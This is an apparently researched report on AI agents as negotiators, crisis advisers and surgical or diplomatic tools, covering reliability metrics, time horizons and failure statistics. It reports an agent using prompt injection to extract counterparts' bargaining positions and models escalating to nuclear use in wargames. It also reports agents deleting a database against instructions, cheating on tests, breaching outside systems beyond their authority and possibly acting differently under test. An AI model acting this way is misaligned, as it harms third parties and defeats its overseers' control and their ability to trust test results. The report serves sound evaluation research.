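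The team scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals and, largely for that reason, earned more points overall in the integrative cases. In the deals they reached, though, they got less for themselves, while dominant agents got more but created less value for the two sides together. Which style is better depends on how much harm a failure to agree would do. Warmth may suit talks on a ceasefire, where failure means more deaths, better than talks on a tariff that both sides could tolerate.

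The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare before its first message. It set its objectives and its walk-away point, estimated what its counterpart wanted, compared strategies, and kept all of this private. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own share.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself did so partly through prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it only as information. The agent used this to make others reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of the field. Some of these agents did something close to reciting secret instructions because the other side's text asked for them, which an ambassador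 would not do. An agent conducting diplomatic talks could face the same attack, because it has to read whatever the other government sends, and its mandate is among the things that government would most like to know.

The competition compared sets of instructions given to the same model, so it could not show whether a better model bargains better. It also did not establish how well agents negotiate against people. In a separate part of the project, 259 people had negotiated with the agents 1,550 times, but Vaccaro and colleagues considered this too little data for a reliable ranking.

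*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) compared models as agents that ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. Agents were scored on the share of the bargaining range they kept, and one that accepted every opening quote would have scored 0.50. The weakest bargainer, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596 and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the type of supplier.

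The agents in that test also rarely walked away. Only 73 of the 12,060 negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers ended without a deal. That may suit a shop that needs stock, but a diplomat sometimes serves a country best by refusing to sign. The agents also never returned to 10.9% of the mid-year negotiations they opened, a lapse that another government could easily take for a snub.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examined agents that bargained with each other on behalf of consumers and merchants. Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their limit, whereas those with tight budgets kept haggling. The average price reduction differed by nearly 9% between the best and worst budget settings. Some agents also overspent, a failure to stay within authority that the next section covers. Accepting the first price within the limit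 is a subtler problem, because the agent obeys its instructions and still gets a bad deal. In diplomacy, an agent allowed to concede up to ten points might concede all ten when four would have been enough. A ministry could give the agent a lower limit than its real one, but it would then lose some deals that it would have accepted.

Models' results differed a good deal in *E-Commerce Bench*, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that a more capable model did not necessarily secure more as the buyer, because more capable models tended towards balanced outcomes. When the researchers tripled the profit margin available to divide, the flagship model's share as buyer stayed fairly stable, while two weaker models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, took a larger share than before. A government that buys the best available model may therefore get an agent that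 is fairer to the other side than the government wants.

Companies already let agents negotiate without a human in each exchange. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Walmart, which in 2022 began using a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. The deals are numerous, similar and fairly small, so Walmart can count the savings and tolerate some bad bargains. A foreign ministry has few such negotiations, although visa-fee schedules or routine procurement for embassies might be similar.

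### Advice in simulated crises

Other experiments have had language models act as governments in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight fictional nations interact for 14 simulated days, with the same model playing all eight. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human feedback, escalated the most.

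The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, tested seven models with individual questions based on about 400 scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In the escalation scenarios, some models often recommended threatening force when that was one of three options. According to Elbaum and Panter, models gave their most aggressive advice to the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

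In the most detailed of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the early Cold War, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

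Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure includes every action at or above the limited nuclear strike rung of the escalation ladder. Some of the higher rungs are threats, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents by moving some nuclear-level actions up the ladder changed it to all-out war.

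The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating action they took was to return their forces to pre-crisis positions, which they did 6.9% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games it seldom went beyond deploying nuclear weapons as a warning, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games with a fixed final turn, it typically escalated as far as threatening the opponent's cities, and it won six out of eight. In one of these games it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that it would use only conventional forces.

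An evaluator who had watched only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too cautious. But diplomatic talks often have a deadline, such as the expiry of a ceasefire or the last night of a summit.

### How far the prompts and rules drive escalation

One objection to these simulations is that the models escalate because the prompts and rules push them to. Payne's own account of his rules strongly supports this.

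In his game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A player that concedes while its opponent attacks therefore loses territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. No rule allows the two sides to win by agreeing a settlement. A threat against cities has only a limited effect on territory until a player has used a tactical nuclear weapon, so using one makes later threats more valuable. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the underlying numbers, but they could see territory change hands after each turn.

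The scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, the models read that hesitation means "total annihilation" and that success requires decisive nuclear action, and in another, that backing down will make allies defect. The scenarios with deadlines are also the ones that mention a first strike or the destruction of the regime, so the deadline alone may not have caused GPT-5.2's change. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of this language.

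The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave in real talks, where a concession can bring something in return. But the rules cannot fully explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the scenario about allies, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in the same scenario within 16 turns.

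Two other studies directly tested the influence of wording. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame on Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because it had little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted. In separate runs, they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

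CSIS and the company Scale AI then studied the question with newer models and a much larger test. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had experts write 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, shuffling the answer options each time. In some escalation prompts, they added that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

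| What changed | Study and models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | Elbaum and Panter; Mistral-7B | Average escalation score fell by 57% |
| Temperature cut from 1.0 to 0.01 | Elbaum and Panter; Mistral-7B | Average escalation score fell by 48% |
| Sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike | Jensen and colleagues; eight models | Share of nuclear threats or use rose significantly in three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points |
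| Country advised: North Korea instead of the United States | Jensen and colleagues; eight models | Share of nuclear threats or use rose from 10% to 31% |
| Nothing except the order of the answers | Jensen and colleagues; eight models | In 24% of cases, the five answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since a user with no technical skill can reduce escalation so much. Their result shows that a careless prompt can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. But they tested only one small model, with ten runs per condition, and tension rose over the 14 days even with the de-escalation prompt. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. This matters because a useful adviser has to avoid war without giving everything away, and in Payne's open-ended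 games GPT-5.2's restraint let opponents take territory from it.

The CSIS results suggest that alarming language has a modest effect on most current models. Five of the eight did not choose nuclear options significantly more often after reading that the state's survival was at stake. But CSIS tested only a few added sentences in a single question, whereas Payne's models played for many turns under rules that rewarded escalation. Payne has released his code, so another team could test the objection much better by changing the scoring to reward mutual restraint, adding the possibility of a settlement, and checking whether the same models still do not concede.

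When asked a single question, the eight models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers. This rate isn't directly comparable with Payne's 95%, because a typical game in Payne's study contained about 31 separate decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 1% of the time, and each choice were independent, about 27% of such games would include it. Even a low rate per decision can therefore be unacceptable over a long crisis.

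The language of the prompt can also change the advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. Differences in nuclear doctrine can't justify this effect, but they may justify some of the variation by country, which makes that variation harder to judge. The models sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first, for example.

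The objection holds against any claim that AI advisers would start a nuclear war in 95% of real crises, but it does not show that their advice is dependable. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

Neither Payne nor the CSIS team gave people the same test as the models. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China wargame, but that study had no nuclear options and used older models. Human experts might also disagree with one another on many of the CSIS questions, or answer them differently a week later.

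In the part of the CSIS benchmark closest to ordinary diplomacy, models had to say whether a state should cooperate with an arms-control agreement. Two of them, GLM and Gemini, declined about 70% of the time. In a smaller check, the researchers reran a few prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Diplomats spend much of their time working out such conditions, so a yes-or-no question does not test most of the skill a ministry would want to assess.

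### Persuasion and mediation

Cicero's weakness at persuasion is probably a poor guide to current systems. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations.

Convincing a diplomat is often not enough to win agreement, because the diplomat's instructions come from a capital that took no part in the conversation. The experiment also took place entirely in text, whereas a diplomat can telephone the other side, as Gabriela Ramos did with the British. A persuasive system may have more influence over the minister it advises than over the other side, since the minister can change the instructions.

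Mediation requires a different skill, which is to find wording that people who disagree can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system put forward the draft with the broadest predicted support, collected written criticisms and produced a revised version.

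Across the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That advantage was fairly small, and the mediators were not professional diplomats. The groups were also less divided after the discussion than before.

The procedure could be useful in real talks, because a mediator often circulates a draft, collects objections and tries again. But the people in the study had no reason to misstate their views, while a delegation may invent an objection in order to trade it away later. They also faced no consequences for endorsing a statement. Two warring parties may both approve of the Habermas Machine's text on power-sharing and still refuse to sign it, because neither trusts the other to disarm and better wording doesn't make their promises more credible.

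### What ministries and mediators use today

The known uses of AI in diplomacy are mostly research, analysis and drafting. In 2024 the US State Department introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat, to help staff draft, translate and summarise documents. Elbaum and Panter report that American national-security agencies have begun to use business versions of public models, and that developers are building tools to help senior officials plan scenarios and compare courses of action. Such planning tools are closer to strategy, and a staff officer could already ask a model for ways to deter a troop movement.

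Mediators have used AI mainly to hear from more people. Since 2020 the United Nations has held online dialogues with hundreds of Yemenis and Libyans at a time, using software that groups typed answers so that mediators can see what participants think. Ramos's team at UNESCO handled its 55,000 comments in a similar way. In all of these cases people still decide what to say to the other side. A later section discusses the legal question of whether an agent could bind a government by speaking on its behalf.

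The crisis experiments are relevant to this advisory work even though no agent is negotiating. An official who asks a model for a recommendation only once can't tell whether it might answer differently the next time. Jensen and colleagues recommend that evaluators repeat each question, shuffle the options and report how often the answers agree. A ministry could do the same with a few more queries before it passes a model's advice to a minister.

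## How reliable current agents are, and whether they stay within their authority

Two surgical robots could each complete 80% of their operations and still give a hospital very different problems. Suppose one always succeeds on ordinary anatomy and always fails on the 20% of patients whose arteries branch unusually. The hospital can scan for those arteries and send those patients to a surgeon. The other robot fails in 20% of operations regardless of anatomy, and no scan can predict which ones. In an average success rate, a dropped piece of gauze and a severed bile duct also count as one failure each, whether the robot stopped and called for help or carried on.

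### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve measures for AI agents, meant to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. The researchers did not test agents in surgery or diplomacy, so the examples below from those fields are illustrations.

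| | How the researchers measure it | In surgery | In diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run the same task several times and compare the results, the actions and the cost | The robot gets the same result on the same anatomy | An official who asks twice gets the same advice |
| Robustness | Rerun the task with tool failures, new data formats or reworded instructions | The robot still works with a different endoscope | The advice is the same in French and in English |
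| Predictability | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results | The robot hands over before a cut it is likely to get wrong | The agent flags a clause it may have misread |
| Safety | Count the broken rules and weight them by harm | A missed grasp matters less than a cut duct | A clumsy phrase matters less than a leaked concession |

The main measure of consistency, outcome consistency, is the mean over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the measure is about how predictable the outcome is. A task on which it succeeds 80% of the time scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. The first robot in the example above would score 1 and the second 0.36.

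Rabanser and colleagues estimated *p* from five runs per task, which inflates the agents' scores somewhat. Five tosses of a fair coin often split four to one or five to nil, so a task with a 50% success rate would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with an 80% success rate would score about 0.49.

Developers often report whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, which can hide inconsistency. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. The first figure is useful to a programmer who needs one good draft out of five, but a hospital operating on five patients needs to know how often all five operations will succeed.

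Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results: when it reports 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent reports higher confidence on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a supervisor decide which cases to take over.

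To score safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one has a weight of 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity one in 1% of tasks, though a hospital would not consider the two equally safe. Because averaging safety with other measures could let good results elsewhere hide a rare disaster, the researchers leave it out of their overall reliability score.

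### What the tests found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

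Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, so any variation between runs came from other sources, such as rounding differences in the hardware. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the data formats, and gave the tools a 20% chance of failing. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked the records for broken rules.

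Consistency was low for every model. Agents that completed a task once often failed when they tried it again, and the newest models were not reliably better. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to attempt the same task. Across runs, the agents tended to take similar kinds of action but in a different order. The order may not matter in a web search, but a surgeon has to clip a vessel before cutting it.

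The agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, though the researchers tested only some of the disturbances that agents meet in practice. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. In the crisis experiments, too, small changes in wording or language altered what models advised.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A supervisor can therefore trust a recent agent's estimate of its overall success rate more than before, but can't count on the agent to identify the cases where it will fail.

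The most encouraging result was that recent models broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But 26 tasks run five times each are far too few to reveal a rare and serious violation, and the language model that judged the records could have made mistakes.

Overall, reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), and a different scaffold might have produced different results. They argue that agents with more autonomy should have to meet a higher standard of reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when someone checks its work,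 but it should not act alone.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and more capable ones now exist. Newer tests mostly report success rates, so they cannot show whether consistency has improved. One such test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026, gives agents up to eight hours to do realistic work in 11 fields. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government work. According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters held both scores down. But every model scored zero in law, the tested field most like drafting a treaty.

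### How errors compound over a long task

If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 99% success on each of its 17 steps, the gallbladder robot would complete the whole task only 84% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time overall, it would need 99.94% success per step, or about one failure in 1,700 steps instead of one in 100.

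An agent that can recover from its errors does much better than this. Suppose it still errs on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs 90% of those errors before they do lasting harm. Only 0.1% of steps then spoil the task, and all 17 steps succeed 98.3% of the time. With the same error rate, it could reach 99% overall by repairing about 94% of its errors. Without its six corrections per operation, the gallbladder robot would have completed fewer than one operation in a thousand, assuming each correction fell on a different step.

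Some errors cannot be repaired, which limits how much recovery can improve reliability. If the robot could correct every error except a wrong cut, its overall success rate would depend only on the two cuts. A 99% success rate on each cut would give 98% overall, and reaching 99% overall would require 99.5% on each. The same limit applies to a negotiating agent's offers once the other side has read them. Extra checks are therefore most valuable immediately before an irreversible step, which is where the Seoul team put its five gates on the electric current.

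The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. They often aren't within one operation, since bad lighting that makes a robot misplace one clip may make it misplace the next. For a given error rate per step, this clustering makes a flawless operation more likely, because the errors are concentrated in fewer patients.

Clustering has the opposite effect when one agent checks another. Suppose an agent gets one message in 100 wrong, and a second agent misses one faulty message in 100. If their errors are independent, only one message in 10,000 goes out wrong. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail. In the worst case, the second agent misses every error the first one makes, and one message in 100 still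 goes out wrong. A ministry that wants an AI to check an AI negotiator should at least use a different model for the checker.

### What time horizons show about long tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how success declines as tasks get longer. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's own working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

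In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too easy to measure them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives the model's horizon at 80% success as four hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones, which would put the model's 80% horizon at about three hours.

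Neither 50% nor 80% is an acceptable success rate for surgery. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result, so others have tried to calculate it. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

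Under this constant-hazard model, the horizon at any success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). For *p* = 0.99 the multiplier is about 1/70, so a 16-hour horizon at 50% success becomes about 14 minutes at 99% and less than a minute and a half at 99.9%.

The model predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 × 16, or about five hours, but the estimates for Mythos Preview are three and four hours. The gap is wider if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. METR's earlier figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That 80% figure was also below the prediction, though Ord considered the difference to be within the noise.

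Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed METR's data with a statistical model in which the risk of failure can change as a task goes on. The risk is constant if the parameter *k* is 1 and falls over the task if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the finding and withdrew his assumption that the risk is constant.

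Falling risk sounds reassuring, and for tasks longer than the 50% horizon it is. For shorter tasks it is bad news, because more of the failures come early. The effect on a 16-hour horizon is large:

| Value of *k* | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| 0.8 | 3.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

The estimates of three and four hours are closest to the middle row, so a few minutes is a better guess for Mythos Preview's 99% horizon than 14 minutes. It is still a guess, because METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, yet Ord calculates that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at very low failure rates. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

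The risk may fall because agents correct some of their errors as they go. Hamilton suggests that people do this better, since *k* for humans was about 0.37. Alternatively, the average may combine tasks that an agent can nearly always do with tasks that it can hardly ever do. The second group produces most of the early failures, so the average risk is lower among the tasks that remain. METR's data give some support to this second explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

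If an agent always fails at certain tasks, its developers could identify those tasks in testing and exclude them from its operating domain, as the hospital did with unusual arteries. Excluding tasks would not eliminate failures that occur at random. GPT-5's results suggest that both kinds of failure are common.

### From software tests to real work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and agents do worse when a task is messy or when people judge the whole result. A negotiation depends on other people and has no automatic score, and an operation requires physical skill that METR doesn't test. The 16-hour figure is therefore not evidence that an agent could conduct a day of talks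 or a long operation.

Even in computing, agents do less well at real work than on the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

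Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that METR's time horizons are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour.

Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Dividing Mythos Preview's four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which is not far from OpenAI's 16. But OpenAI's figure describes agents in use months later, when the horizon should have been longer. Naam is therefore probably right that the tests overstate what agents can do in practice, though by less than the difference between the unadjusted figures. Ambassadors and senior surgeons are also specialists, so a horizon based on newcomers' times would be misleading in their fields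 too.

Work that depends on judgement seems to be harder still. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The Newsroom America article, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, links the weakness to training. Developers improve models most easily by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and diplomacy has few such answers.

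### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can exceed its authority while completing its task. If a negotiating agent secures a treaty by conceding more than its mandate allows, a benchmark that counts agreements will record a success. Rabanser and colleagues mention two ordinary cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bought something without the user's confirmation.

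On τ-bench the newer models broke fewer rules, but agents have done much worse in some tests of other kinds of task. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's tests of whether agents behave as intended, agents broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. The count does not distinguish trivial breaches from serious ones. The difference from τ-bench probably reflects the tasks as well as the models. Refunding the wrong amount does little to help an airline's agent, whereas breaking a rule is often the quickest way to reach the goal in a cybersecurity test. A low violation rate on one kind of work is therefore poor evidence of how often agents will break rules on another, especially where doing so would help them succeed.

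METR (2026) found the same pattern when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to find the hidden tests or the expected answer. The cheating also made the model's ability harder to measure, because its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

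Several tests in 2026 affected organisations that were not taking part. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Pan and colleagues classify cases like these as failures at several levels. The agent escaped its test environment, continued after it should have stopped and acted on systems without permission, and the people in charge did not supervise the test closely enough.

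These breaches show that instructing an agent to stay inside a test environment may not be enough to keep it there. They are not evidence of how often an agent would overstep in ordinary use, because developers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards for such evaluations and the agents had instructions to attack something. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests.

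Delegation can make the problem worse. An agent given a large task may divide it among other agents, which may divide it again. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which, in some hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more of the work. A foreign ministry might see the higher completion rate and not notice that the agents followed its mandate less closely at each stage.

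Pan and colleagues recommend that developers specify an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but restrict its access as if it were an untrusted account on a computer network. They want written limits turned into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. For example, a ministry could let an agent draft any message but block it from sending one that contains a figure above a set limit.

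Checks like this work only for limits that a program can recognise. A program can detect a tariff above 10%, but it could not easily enforce an instruction to concede nothing that would embarrass an ally, and much of a diplomat's mandate consists of instructions like that.

### When an agent behaves differently under test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. It may behave differently if it detects the test, for instance from invented names, unusually tidy files or a problem that looks like a published benchmark. Researchers call such detection evaluation awareness. The agent may not be trying to deceive anyone, since training on many artificial tasks could give it habits that it doesn't apply elsewhere.

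Suppose that an agent exceeds its authority in 5% of real tasks but never in a task that it identifies as a test, and that it identifies 90% of tests. Testers will observe violations in only 0.5% of trials, a tenth of the real rate. Running ten times as many trials will make their estimate of the 0.5% more precise but bring it no closer to the real rate. Statistical confidence measures only the error from having too few trials, so it doesn't account for differences between the trials and real use.

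Payne's simulations could overstate the danger as easily as understate it, because a model that treats a fictional nuclear crisis as a game might escalate more readily than it would when advising a real minister. METR also believes that the prompts used in a test can affect how often a model cheats.

Diplomatic agents are more exposed to this problem than the surgical robots built so far. Policies such as the one that operated on the rabbits turn camera images into movements and have no obvious way to represent the idea of a test. They may still fail when a hospital looks different from the laboratory. A language model that plans an operation or conducts a negotiation can pick up clues that it is being tested from anything it reads. Talks between invented countries are easy to recognise as artificial, and a ministry cannot rehearse with the government it will be negotiating with.

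Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by using documents from past negotiations, but the model's training data may include the outcome. A better check would compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work where a mistake can do little harm, such as scheduling meetings or drafting messages that an official reads before sending. If the agent exceeds its instructions more often in real work, the tests underestimate how often it does so. Matching rates would give some reassurance about routine work, but the agent could still behave differently when the stakes are high.

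## How much testing it takes to show that serious failures are rare

Even a realistic test can be nearly worthless as evidence about rare failures if it is too short. Suppose that an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so a clean run is evidence against high values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper confidence bound, which comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

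*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Once *n* is above about 30, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The gallbladder robot's eight successes in eight are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. When a test includes failures, the upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which that few failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For the rabbit appendectomies, with one failure in four, the bound is 75%. The true rates may be much lower, but the tests were too small to show it. The bounds also apply only to cases like those tested, such as the gallbladder robot's prepared organs.

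### Counting bile duct injuries

A surgeon removing a gallbladder cuts the cystic duct but must leave the common bile duct intact, because it carries bile from the liver to the bowel. Mistaking one for the other is among the worst errors in the operation, because the patient may need major repair surgery and can suffer lasting liver damage. Estimates of how often surgeons injure the common bile duct vary with the hospitals studied and the definition of injury, but 0.3% is a reasonable working figure for keyhole surgery.

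To show with 95% confidence that a robot's injury rate is no higher than 0.3%, a developer would need about 1,000 operations without an injury. If the surgeons' rate were 0.5%, the developer would need about 600, and if it were 0.2%, about 1,500.

This is a hard test to pass. A robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would get through 1,000 operations without an injury only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true injury rate would have to be about 0.02%, one-thirteenth of theirs. A test that allows some injuries gives a good robot a better chance of passing but needs more operations, about 1,600 if it allows one injury and 2,100 if it allows two. The developer has to choose the number of operations in advance, because adding patients until the results look good makes it easier for an unsafe robot to pass.

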